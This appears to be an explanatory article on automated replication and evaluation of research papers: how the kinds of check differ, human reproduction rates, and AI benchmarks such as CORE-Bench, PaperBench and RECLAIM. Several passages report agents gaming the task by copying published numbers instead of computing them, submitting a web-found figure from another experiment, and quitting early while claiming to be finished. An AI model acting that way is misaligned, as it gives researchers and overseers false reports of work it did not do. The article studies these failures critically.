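# Automated replication and evaluation of research papers: how strong it may become and which honest errors persist

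## What it means to check a paper, and how often papers held up before AI

Automated replication and evaluation of research papers means using AI systems to check whether the results in a scientific paper hold up. An automated checker may rerun the authors' program, write a new one from the paper's description, test the claim on fresh data, search the text for mistakes, or grade the whole paper. Human researchers did all of this before language models could, but slowly and for few papers. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* that recent crowd-sourced efforts in social science occupied hundreds of trained people and covered a negligible fraction of the literature. Research groups have also built benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for AI systems that attempt the same work. Interpreting a benchmark score requires knowing which kind of check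 it involves and how often papers pass when people do the checking.

### Five checks on one mistaken paper

Fields define "reproducibility" and "replication" differently. The Association for Computing Machinery uses "reproducibility" only when an independent team gets the reported results with the authors' own code and data, according to *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026). In *ReproducedPapers.org*, Yildiz and colleagues (2020) label a paper "replicated" when someone has implemented it from scratch, whereas social scientists usually use "replication" to mean gathering new data. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* found that only 23 of 49 large projects clearly defined the term. It is safer to describe a check by what the checker does. An invented example shows the differences.

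Suppose a team gives 400 pupils extra tutoring, leaves another 400 without it, and tests everyone in maths and reading. The team reports that tutoring raised maths scores by 8 points and reading scores by 1. But nobody on the team has noticed that one line of its analysis program swaps the "maths" and "reading" labels. The true gains are 1 point in maths and 8 in reading.

**Computational reproduction** means rerunning the authors' own code on their own data. Here the rerun returns 8 points for maths, which matches the published table exactly but is still wrong. A rerun catches a missing file, a number that someone mistyped when copying it from the program's output to the table, or a result that changes with the software version. It cannot show that the program does what the authors think it does. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness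 of Open Science in AI* that a match may not reflect a true finding unless the people rerunning the code also read and understand it.

**Reimplementation** means writing new code from the paper's description and checking whether it gives the reported result. A second team might write its own program, run it on the raw test scores and get 1 point for maths instead of the reported 8. Either team could have made a mistake, so someone has to compare the two programs. If the authors share only a cleaned file in which the labels are already swapped, the second team inherits the mistake and also gets 8 points. Reimplementation tests the paper's description as much as its result. If the description leaves out a choice that matters, such as whether to count pupils who changed schools mid-year, the new program can give a different result even though nobody has made a mistake in the analysis. Such an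 omission is called underspecification.

**New-data replication** tests the claim on data that the first team did not use. Another team tutors other pupils and finds a gain of about 1 point in maths. Of the five checks, only this one directly tests whether tutoring helps with maths, regardless of any errors in the first team's program. However, it cannot locate the faulty line of code, and the disappointing result could also be due to different pupils, different tutors or bad luck in the sample.

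A **reading check** looks for errors in the text, formulas, tables and figures without running anything. It can find percentages that do not add up, a wrong sign in an equation, or a conclusion stronger than the table supports. In the tutoring paper, the abstract agrees with the table and the explanation of why tutoring helps with maths sounds sensible, so reading the paper reveals no error. If the code is public, a reader can see the swapped labels there.

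An **overall quality score** is a single mark for the paper, like those conference referees give. A randomised trial with 800 pupils and a clear write-up may well earn a high score. The score combines design, clarity, novelty and correctness, so a good paper with one fatal error can get the same score as a mediocre paper with none.

A related check keeps the data and varies the analysis. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) calls this robustness, meaning whether a result survives other, equally justifiable ways of analysing the same data. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested this in 100 studies by giving one claim from each to at least five independent analysts. Even this check would not catch the problem in the tutoring paper if all five analysts worked from the tidied file, because they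 would agree with each other and with the paper.

### The honest case

Checking is non-adversarial when neither side sets out to deceive. Authors and checkers may be careless, too attached to a hypothesis or wrong, but nobody has invented data or deliberately hidden a flaw. The tutoring team fits this definition. So does a researcher who tries several analyses, sincerely comes to believe the most flattering one and reports only that. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) lists coding mistakes, transcription errors and faulty record keeping among the causes of irreproducible results, and notes that even the most experienced researchers make such errors.

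If honest authors post code, it is the code they ran, or at least the code they think they ran, and they have no motive to mislead a checker who asks them questions. Their honesty helps the checker in these ways, but it does not make errors easier to see. Authors who believe a wrong number write a coherent paper around it, and readers have to judge the paper mostly by its coherence.

Kohler and colleagues found that, in early versions of their system, AI models with access to the published results often copied them instead of computing anything. Copying ruins the check whether or not anything like intent is behind it, so the models should not have access to those results.

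### How to score a checker

Most AI systems that run experiments are agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, in a loop. It issues a command, reads the result and repeats until it finishes or stops. The software that gives the model its tools, instructions and memory is called the scaffold. Scores depend on both the model and the scaffold. For example, Kohler and colleagues got better results from GPT-5.4 in one scaffold than in two others.

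To score a checker, testers need an answer key, which is a set of correct verdicts established independently of the checker. Suppose they have 100 papers and know that 20 contain an error. The checker flags 25 papers, including 15 of the 20 with errors.

- **Recall** is the share of the real errors that it found: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- **Precision** is the share of its alarms that were right: 15 of 25, or 60%.
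- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67.

The harmonic mean punishes imbalance. A checker that flags every paper has perfect recall, but its precision is 20% and its F1 only 0.33. (Where the question is whether an attempt at replication succeeded, recall is the share of truly successful attempts that the checker recognises.)

Precision also depends on how common errors are. The checker above raised a false alarm on 10 of the 80 sound papers, or one in eight. At the same rates, in a set of 1,000 papers of which 20 contain an error, it would still find 15 of them but raise about 120 false alarms, so its precision would drop to about 11%. Precision measured on a test set with many errors is therefore a poor estimate of precision on the ordinary literature.

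Often there is no single number to match, so testers write a rubric, a list of criteria that they grade one by one and combine into a total. They frequently use a language model, called a judge, to grade the attempt or the paper. Because a judge can also be wrong, Kohler and colleagues instead used a fixed rule to compare each cell of a rebuilt table with the original.

A rule for deciding whether a recovered number matches the published one needs a tolerance, which is how far apart the two can be. If the published effect is 8.0 and the recovered one is 7.3, about 9% lower, Miske and colleagues would call it approximately reproduced, because they allow a difference of 15% (and of 0.05 in p-values). Kohler and colleagues would give it a B, because they limit an A to differences of up to 2%. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, accepted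 anything within 10% as a last resort. For claims about speed, he required only the same order of magnitude, so a 300-fold gain could confirm a 700-fold one. Because tolerances differ, success rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

### How often papers passed when people checked them

Raff's study is the usual reference point for machine learning. Between 2012 and 2017 he tried to implement 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, without looking at the authors' code, and he left out any paper whose code he had seen before succeeding. A paper passed if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims with his own code, and 162 (63.5%) did. Papers passed more often if he needed to read them fewer times or if they specified their hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training a model). The pass rate did not differ significantly by year of publication or by whether the authors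 had released code.

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that in Raff's data, 85% of results held up when the authors helped and 4% when they did not respond. It also warns that authors who knew their results were solid may have been more willing to answer. Gundersen and colleagues suspect that Raff's figure of 63.5% is too high. Raff did all the work himself, on topics close to his own software library, and they think that knowing the earlier methods could have helped him with the later ones. Raff had looked for such an effect and found no significant link between his success and the year he first tried a paper.

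Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the 30 needed data or hardware that the team could not get. The team spent at most 40 hours on each of the other 22, and reproduced six fully and five partly. It succeeded at least partly on 6 of the 7 papers for which it had both code and data, and on 5 of the 15 for which it had only data. It is believable that having the code helps, but seven papers are very few, and one matching experiment was enough for a partial success. Gundersen and colleagues also cite three other attempts to run released code, which had much lower success rates of 25% to 32%. The paper that introduced *CORE-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents, reports a result in between. It examined 28 attempts from a 2022 reproducibility challenge in which code and data were fully available, and counted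 10 papers that reproduced only in part.

The largest recent figures come from social science, from a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Miske and colleagues, a team that includes Brian Nosek and Timothy Errington, drew 600 papers at random from 62 journals, published between 2009 and 2018. Authors supplied data for 144, and the team found source data for 38 more. Of the 143 papers it assessed, the team rated 53.6% as precisely reproducible and 73.5% as at least approximately reproducible. Where several analysts had tried the same claim, the team chose among their results using rules that favoured the paper.

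The version of the paper that the journal accepted, whose totals differ slightly from the printed ones, breaks the rate down by what the analysts had to work with:

| Material available | Kind of check | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | Computational reproduction, with repairs where needed | 88% |
| Authors' data only | Reimplementation | 73% |
| Source data only | Reimplementation, including preparation of the data | 38% |

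Even in the top row, the code ran with minimal effort for only 63% of papers. These rates all exclude papers that nobody could test. Of the full 600, the team reproduced 17.5% at least approximately. The share appears even lower in hydrology, where *Assessing data availability and research reproducibility in hydrology and water resources* estimated that between 0.6% and 6.8% of 1,989 articles from 2017 were reproducible, and that only 28% came with any of the necessary materials.

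Replicating a claim with new data is a harder test. A companion study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026), retested 274 claims from 164 papers. Counted by paper, 49.3% gave a statistically significant result in the original direction. The median effect, measured as a correlation, shrank from 0.25 to 0.10. Some shrinkage was bound to happen because the team retested only positive findings, which tend to include lucky overestimates. "About half" is a fair summary of the human baseline for new data, but the replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across the 13 measures of success the team applied.

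### Why a failed reproduction does not show that a paper is false

A check can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true. Miske and colleagues list several: the data may differ from the original file, the software may have changed, the analyst may make a mistake or give up too early, or the paper may not fully describe its procedure. In five of Gundersen and colleagues' reproductions, the dataset they found online did not match the one in the paper, and all five failed. They also ran out of time on 12 of their 22 papers.

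The table above supports the same conclusion. The pass rate falls from 88% to 38% as the analysts have more to reconstruct, and the findings themselves are unlikely to get that much worse from row to row. Part of the gap may reflect real differences in quality, since authors who share everything may also be more careful, but much of it probably comes from missing instructions.

A replication that collects new data can also miss a true effect through sampling error, or because the new setting differs in some way that nobody thought important. The replications by Tyner and colleagues had a median statistical power (the probability of detecting an effect as large as the original one) of 99.6%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain most of their failures if the original effects were as large as first reported. They still don't treat any single failure as a refutation, and they are equally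 firm that a single success proves little, because the original study and the replication may share a flawed measure.

A failed check counts less against a paper if sound papers often fail the same check, but how often they do is rarely known. So the useful step after a mismatch is to find its cause. In the tutoring case, the second team got 1 point where the paper reported 8, but they could have misread the description or used a different data file. The mismatch becomes evidence of an error in the paper once someone opens the first team's program and finds the line with the swapped labels.

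## Rerunning released code

People who checked papers by hand succeeded most often when the authors had supplied both code and data. Computational reproduction is also the check on which AI agents have improved most visibly, and the benchmark CORE-Bench has tracked their progress since 2024.

### What an agent does in CORE-Bench Hard

The team behind *CORE-Bench* took 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science from CodeOcean, a website where authors deposit code together with the software it needs. They kept 45 of these papers for the test. At the Hard level, the agent receives a paper's code, its data and a README (a text file of instructions), but not the file that would rebuild the authors' software environment automatically. It then has to do four things:

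1. Read the README and the task, and work out which script produces the requested result.
2. Install the programming language and libraries, in versions that work together.
3. Run the script and repair whatever stops it, such as a file path that exists only on the author's computer.
4. Search the output for the requested values, which may be in a text log, a table or a figure, and write them into an answer file.

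A CORE-Bench question might ask for a neural network's test accuracy after ten rounds of training, or for a correlation shown in a plot. An agent passes a task only if it correctly answers every question about the paper. To make the answer key, the team ran each paper's code three times. They accept a number if it lies within the range that should contain a further run's result 95% of the time.

Most of the work in rerunning released code is repair. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must rerun a classification program. The program crashes because it loads data with 16 parallel processes, and the name of the program's folder is too long for the channel these processes use to communicate. GPT-5.4 worked this out from the crash, switched off parallel loading and got the right answer.

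### From 21% to saturation

In 2024 the best agent, GPT-4o in a purpose-built scaffold called CORE-Agent, passed 21% of the Hard tasks. Agents often kept trying to install the same library until they ran out of budget, and raising the budget from $4 to $10 per task helped little. On the public *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scores 33%, and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, scores 51%.

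The largest jump came in December 2025, when *CORE-Bench is solved* (Kapoor, 2025) reported a result that Nicholas Carlini had submitted. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with the CORE-Agent scaffold but 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Kapoor's team then read the failed attempts, judged that the automatic grader had rejected eight correct answers, and dropped one task because its dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%.

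Nadgir and colleagues then built a repaired version with 39 tasks, CORE-Bench v1.1. The top agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent, scored 100%, and the next four tied at 97.4%, each missing one task. The benchmark is now saturated, meaning the leading scores are too close to the maximum and to each other to rank the agents. With only 39 tasks, however, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 91%.

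The rise from 21% to 100% somewhat overstates the agents' progress, because the test also changed. Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent scored 42% on the old version and 82% on v1.1. Still, most of the improvement is probably real, since Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached 78% on the old tasks under the old grading.

The agents' own confidence does not help identify the remaining failures. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each and asked them afterwards how sure they were. The agents passed 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%, and no agent's confidence ratings distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance.

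### The same model in different scaffolds

On v1.1, GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort scored 94.9% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. The best result on the whole benchmark also came from CORE-Agent, so it is not simply a bad scaffold.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Model maker's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
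| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% (medium effort) | 84.6% (high effort) | 94.9% (medium), 97.4% (high) |

The classification task shows that a failure can depend on both the model and the scaffold. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to the wrong folder. Opus 4.6 noticed this and recreated the links. GPT-5.4 instead searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from a different experiment. More generally, agents that found the cause of a problem and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, against 68% for those that replaced the released program with their own. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches, so it is not only because agents rewrite the hardest programs. Agents chose the direct fix 82% of the time in Codex CLI but only 49% in CORE-Agent.

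The comparison isn't entirely fair, because CORE-Agent allowed five hours per task and the other scaffolds allowed 45 minutes. The shorter limit may explain part of why Opus 4.6 scored lower in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, since five of its seven failures in Claude Code were timeouts. In one of those five, it had already computed the right value. GPT-5.4 scored poorly in CORE-Agent even with the longer limit, so lack of time cannot explain that result.

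Even updating a scaffold can change a model's score. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in one version of Codex CLI than in a later one, in which it issued fewer commands and wrote much less. A score on this kind of task therefore reflects both the model and the specific version of the scaffold, and a low score may be weak evidence of the model's ability.

### Errors in the answer key

Capable agents also exposed mistakes in the benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues searched the agents' logs, partly by hand and partly with a language model, and found errors in 15 of the 45 original Hard tasks. Seven had grading rules that rejected correct answers, for instance because the answer key used a rounded number from a figure and the agent gave the unrounded number from a text file. Four tasks were impossible, and three had unclear questions. In the remaining task, the question asked for the highest value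 on an axis, but the key gave the lowest.

In 20 tasks, four of which also had one of these errors, an agent could get the answer without reproducing anything. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the order in which a common plotting library assigns its colours. Another required only counting the rows in a file that came with the paper. Altogether, 31 of the 45 tasks had at least one flaw. Because the errors lowered scores and the shortcuts could raise them, the net effect on earlier scores is unclear.

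Although the CORE-Bench team had checked its tasks by hand, these flaws went unnoticed for more than a year. Weak agents rarely got past installing the software, so they seldom reached a shortcut or gave a correct answer that the grader could wrongly reject. Repeated runs didn't always reveal flaws either. In one task, the code gave the same answer in all three of the testers' runs. Several agents' puzzling failures then prompted two more runs, which showed that the answer varied.

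### Other fields and untidier packages

To see whether the high scores carry over to other subjects, Nadgir and colleagues assembled 19 more tasks: ten from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. They ran 12 agents, all in Codex CLI. Two scored 100%, and the lowest scored 84.2%, missing three tasks. This is good evidence that the skill extends beyond the original fields, but the scores are probably a little too high. The team removed five tasks after examining the ones these same agents had got wrong, and people look less hard for faults in tasks that agents pass.

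All these tasks are also easier than ordinary ones. CodeOcean packages are unusually tidy, and the CORE-Bench team selected papers whose code ran in under 45 minutes, needed only a simple command and gave stable results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) used packages from five online repositories and left missing libraries and hard-coded file paths unrepaired. The team wrote 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, and removed paper titles and author names so that agents could not look up the results.

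Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code answered 93.4% of these tasks correctly, and GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex CLI answered 62.1%. GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 97.4% on CORE-Bench v1.1, also in Codex CLI. Part of the drop came from packages it could not get to run, since it gave no answer on 17.8% of the tasks. Alizadeh and colleagues also blocked web search, which Nadgir and colleagues had allowed.

The rates are lower when counted by paper. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers and Codex for 35.8%. These figures are more relevant to whether a whole paper reproduces, though they still cover only the results that the testers chose. They can't be used to estimate how often papers in these fields reproduce, because the testers included only results they had reproduced themselves, apart from ten deliberately impossible tasks.

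Alizadeh and colleagues then gave both agents the 28 social-science papers in CORE-Bench. Both got 100% of tasks right when titles and author names were visible. With the names removed, Claude Code got 88.9% right and Codex 76.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents had been retrieving some of the answers rather than computing them, which is plausible given what GPT-5.4 did in the classification task. But editing the files may also have broken some packages. Codex had answered every task before the edits and gave no answer on 16.7% after them.

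### Judging whether a paper reproduces

In CORE-Bench every paper reproduces, and the agent only has to recover the output. A journal editor has a different question, namely whether the output agrees with the paper and whether the code is sound. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *REPRO-Bench*, put that question to agents for 112 social-science papers that experts had already checked. The agent received the paper, its code and data, and a list of findings, and gave a score from 1 to 4:

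- 1: the main findings do not reproduce (20 papers)
- 2: the code has minor errors or inconsistencies, but the findings survive (36 papers)
- 3: the only problems are in reporting, such as a number rounded twice (8 papers)
- 4: the main findings reproduce fully (48 papers)

CORE-Agent, the best of three existing agents, matched the experts' score for 21.4% of papers. Random guessing would match 25%, and giving every paper a 4 would match 43%. Hu and colleagues then built an improved agent that matched 36.6%, still less than giving every paper a 4. *PaperRepro* (2026) reports a relative gain of 21.9% over that agent, which implies a match rate of about 45%.

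These results look worse than they are because the scoring gives no credit for near misses. An agent that overlooks a rounding error loses as much as one that approves a paper whose findings do not hold up. Hu and colleagues also tested their agents before the models that saturated CORE-Bench existed, so the 21.4% figure is out of date. But even PaperRepro, from March 2026, only just beats a rule that approves everything, so the evidence that agents can make this judgement is much weaker than the evidence that they can run code.

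The judgement is harder partly because the agent needs to see the paper, which contains the expected answer. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this with the ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. Without the paper, both agents correctly reported this every time. With the PDF in the folder, Claude Code was right 63.3% of the time and Codex 90.0%, because they tended to copy the published number from the text. Across all 221 tasks, the PDF slightly improved both agents' scores, so the average alone would have hidden these errors.

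Another prompt, which an honest researcher might write, asked the agent to explore defensible alternative analyses and select results close to the published ones. With this prompt, Claude Code scored 70.0% on the impossible tasks and Codex 60.0%. Claude Code did no worse than with the PDF alone, so the wording seems to have harmed only Codex. There were only ten such tasks, so the exact rates deserve little weight. Even so, it seems wise to show the agent the published results only after it has computed its own.

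Agents can find some problems without running the code. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,149 recent machine-learning papers with their code repositories and asked them to predict what would stop someone from reproducing the results. They checked the predictions against problems that users had reported on GitHub, and instructed the agents not to look at those reports, search the internet or run any code. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, named at least one problem related to a user's report for about 90% of the papers.

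Such a check is cheap enough for authors to run before they publish. The 90% is a lenient measure, though, because an agent gets credit for a single "related" guess in a long list, even if it didn't find the faulty line. Li and colleagues found the agents better at identifying the right general area than the exact place. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the agents' other warnings were false alarms.

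### What a successful rerun leaves untested

CORE-Bench takes its answer key from the output of the authors' code, and the CORE-Bench team did not check that output against the numbers printed in the paper. An agent can therefore get full marks on a paper with a mistyped table. An agent that did compare the output with the printed numbers would still miss a mistake in the code itself, such as the swapped labels in the tutoring example.

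Mistakes of this kind are common. Hu and colleagues cite a mass reproduction of papers from leading economics and political science journals, in which 25% of the papers had coding errors, not counting trivial ones such as missing packages and wrong file paths. They also describe a real case similar to the swapped labels, in a 2018 paper by Christensen and Timmins. A line of code set "color" to zero for both people recorded as white and people recorded as "other". The program ran without an error message, and correcting the line changed the main findings significantly.

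## Rebuilding machine-learning results from the paper

Reimplementation, or writing new code from the paper's description, is more likely than a rerun to expose a faulty line like the one in Christensen and Timmins's program. But agents are much worse at it than at rerunning code. Machine learning is a natural field for testing them because its experiments run on computers, so an agent can in principle repeat them from start to finish.

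### PaperBench, the starting point in 2025

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to rebuild the experiments of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Agents received each paper with a list of clarifications from its authors. They could search the web but were not allowed to use the authors' code or anyone else's replication. They had to write all the code themselves, including a script that ran every experiment. The testers then ran this script on a fresh machine, which helped them tell computed results from numbers the agent had merely typed in.

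One author of each paper helped the team write a rubric in the form of a tree. The whole replication is at the top and branches into the paper's main contributions, then into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 such items. Each item covers whether the right code appears to be there, whether it ran, or whether the result agrees with the paper, and a judge passes or fails it. The score at each branch, including the top, is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

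Suppose a paper has two contributions, and the first has twice the weight of the second. The first is graded on three equally weighted items: writing the code, running it, and matching the result. The agent manages the first two, so this contribution scores 2/3. The second is graded equally on writing the code and getting the result. The agent only writes the code, so this contribution scores 1/2. The total is (2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/2) / 3, or about 61%, although the agent reproduced no results. A PaperBench score therefore measures progress towards a replication rather than the share of results that held up.

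In the main test, agents had up to 12 hours and one GPU (the type of chip that trains neural networks). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 21.0%, followed by OpenAI's o1 with 13.2%. The other four models scored 6% or less. Most models often quit early, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and told the agents to work in small steps, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 16.1%, so the scaffold changed the ranking, as it had on CORE-Bench.

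For comparison, the team recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. Three of them attempted each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. On three of these papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 averaged 26.6%. o1 was ahead at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because they could use AI assistants and only the best of three attempts at each paper counted.

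The 41.4% doesn't mean that most of the results were false. The participants had limited time, and Starace and colleagues don't expect even the authors' own code to earn full marks, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs.

These scores are out of date, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) found no later results to compare with the human baseline. OpenAI still included PaperBench in its system card for GPT-5.2 (a safety report published with the model), and it used a ten-paper version for GPT-5.2-Codex. Results from that version are not directly comparable with those from the original 20 papers. Progress on a related test suggests how far the launch scores may lag behind what agents can do now. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, the top agent on MLE-bench, a set of past machine-learning contests, scored 17% in October 2024, and by February 2026 the record was 64%.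 However, MLE-bench rewards any method that works well, so it doesn't test whether an agent can follow someone else's description.

### Hiding more and more of the code

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that had only part of a paper's code, whereas CORE-Bench supplies all of it and PaperBench supplies none. Its benchmark, AutoExperiment, uses 85 functions (named blocks of code that each do one job), averaging 26 lines, from the code of four papers that other researchers had already replicated. Each task deletes the contents of one to five functions and removes all numerical results from the paper's text. The agent must write the missing code, run the experiments and report the results. It passes only if every result is within 5% of what the original code gave.

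With one function missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the tasks and GPT-4o 35.3%. With two missing, they passed 9.6% and 8.5%. With five missing, most models passed almost none.

Simple multiplication explains much of the drop in scores from single functions to whole programs. An agent that gets one function right 36.5% of the time would get two right about 13% of the time if the functions were independent, and five right less than 1% of the time. Moderate progress on single functions could therefore raise whole-program scores a great deal. At 90% per function, an agent would get all five right 59% of the time. The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, so the way scores fall as the number of functions grows is more informative today than the percentages themselves.

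When only one function was missing, GPT-4o passed 34.1% of tasks without the paper, almost as many as with it, because it could often infer the function from the surrounding code. With four functions missing and no paper, it passed none. So a checker that fills a small gap in released code may barely test the paper's description. It may instead copy assumptions, including mistaken ones, from the rest of the code.

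Agents also needed the chance to debug. The first attempt crashed about 69% of the time. GPT-4o passed only 8.3% of the one-function tasks when it had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, compared with 35.3% when it could react to what happened.

### RECLAIM: 100 recent papers, one number each

The broadest recent test, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026), uses 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, another large meeting on machine learning. It grades one number per paper, fixed in advance, rather than hundreds of items. That number comes from the experiment that needs the least compute while still supporting the paper's central claim. Each paper also has a limit on GPU time, up to 96 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip.

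One of the papers introduces SharpZO, a method for adapting CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to a new task by adjusting its prompt. SharpZO tries small changes and compares the results, which avoids the calculations in ordinary training that use more memory. The replication target is 79.42% accuracy at sorting the satellite images in the EuroSAT dataset by land use, after training on 16 labelled examples of each category.

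The agent gets the source text of the paper, any supplement, links to whatever the authors released, and the target number. It does not get the exact configuration of the experiment. For SharpZO it has to:

1. Work out from the paper which version of CLIP, how many examples and which settings belong to the 79.42%.
2. Obtain CLIP and the images, and install software that runs on the testers' machines.
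3. Tune the prompt with the authors' method.
4. Measure the accuracy on the EuroSAT test images and compare it with the target.

The run succeeds if the agent gets 79.42%, within the tolerance, by running an experiment itself. The judge is Claude Sonnet 5, whose verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders. It traces the number back through the logs and gives a score from 0 to 10. A score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction, and a number copied from the paper scores 0.

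Salunkhe and colleagues divided the papers into tiers by what their authors had released. They ran four agents, based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

| Tier | What the authors released | Best agent | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and trained model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Retrain | Code and data | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 33 (27%) |
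| Reimplement | No code, but the data are public | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 of 33 (15%) |

The four agents succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts, or 18%. Every agent did worst where it had no code. The difference between the first two tiers is less certain. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's gap between 41% and 27% could be due to chance, and the other three agents did about equally well in both.

The three tiers have nearly equal numbers of papers, but when the team sorted a sample of 687 NeurIPS papers, 33% fell in the first tier, 44% in the second and 13% in the third. Weighted by these shares, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate is about 30%. This is a rough estimate for the conference, because the selection favoured papers with cheap experiments.

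The 41% on RECLAIM is far below the near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench, even though agents had the authors' code in both. RECLAIM agents have to identify the right experiment themselves, while CORE-Bench specifies which output to find. Their results must also match the number printed in the paper, so an honest misprint can make an agent fail in RECLAIM but not in CORE-Bench. Part of the gap probably also comes from the agents, because RECLAIM did not include the models that scored highest on CORE-Bench.

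### Where the runs went wrong

Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model read the logs and label each run with its main problem. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Main problem | Runs | How it could look for SharpZO |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful run, but the result is outside the tolerance | 76 | The agent follows the method and gets an accuracy too far from 79.42% |
| Method written but never checked against the paper | 63 | The agent's own version of the method has a bug, and it compares no part of it with the paper's numbers |
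| Wrong experiment | 46 | The agent uses 8 examples per category instead of 16 |
| Wrong released artifact measured | 38 | The agent tests a prompt that the authors tuned for other images |
| Failure before any number appeared | 31 | The program crashes while loading the images |
| Software that would not install | 24 | A library has no version for the testers' processors |
| Experiment never launched | 13 | The agent writes the code and stops |
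| Number copied from released files | 9 | The agent reports an accuracy from a results file that came with the code |

The model labelled another 72 runs as successes and left 28 without a label. (The judge counted 73 successes, one of which appears here as a wrong artifact.)

Of the 63 runs with an unchecked method, 38 were on papers without released code. In the successful runs on such papers, the agents compared the part they had rebuilt with a figure in the paper before running the full experiment on GPUs, as a good human programmer would. The stronger agents skipped this check less often than the weaker ones.

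Stronger agents were no better at avoiding the wrong artifact. The authors may be partly responsible, because for seven papers a setting in the released files differed from the one in the text. An agent that follows the files will run a different experiment from one that follows the paper, and neither can tell from the documents alone which experiment produced the published number. This discrepancy is an honest error that a checker could usefully report, but a benchmark that scores only the number gives no credit for noticing it.

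Lack of computing power does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Failed runs used an average of 29% of their available GPU time. On the 12 papers with the largest budgets, the agents used only 6.2% of their GPU time and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. These percentages may exaggerate how early the agents gave up, because the team had to estimate 80 of the 100 budgets itself and may have set them too high. But PaperBench's agents also tended to stop early, and o1 gained little from its later hours. Extra time probably helps only an agent that can tell what is wrong with its first attempt.

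Many agents came close to a paper's published result without matching it. On papers where they had to train the model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 got at least a partial result in about two thirds of their runs, and MiniMax-M2.7 in about a quarter. The share of full reproductions on these papers varied less, from 15% to 27% across all four agents.

### How much a failed rebuild counts against a paper

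RECLAIM's rates don't show the limit of what agents could do in September 2026. Salunkhe and colleagues tested no Claude, GPT or Gemini model because of cost. They used the same simple scaffold for every model, which keeps the comparison even but may hold some models back, as CORE-Agent did with GPT-5.4. Each agent also tried each paper only once, so the rates are imprecise. With 9 successes in 33 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 44%. However, the models are newer than the papers and may have been trained on some of the released code, which would raise their scores.

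The test also lacks a human reproduction of the same papers on the same machines. For the 76 faithful runs that missed the target, nobody knows whether the agent made a subtle mistake, the result varies from run to run, or the published number is wrong. Raff's success rate from rebuilding papers by hand is not a substitute, because he had no time limit and judged each paper's claims as a whole.

If an agent usually fails to replicate papers, its failure on a given paper is weak evidence against that paper. Suppose that 20% of papers report a wrong number, and that an agent reproduces the reported number for 15% of the sound papers and none of the wrong ones. Out of 100 papers, it fails on all 20 wrong ones and 68 of the 80 sound ones, so a failure raises the probability that the number is wrong from 20% to only about 23%. If the agent succeeded on 95% of the sound papers, it would fail on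 four of them, and a failure would raise the probability to 83%.

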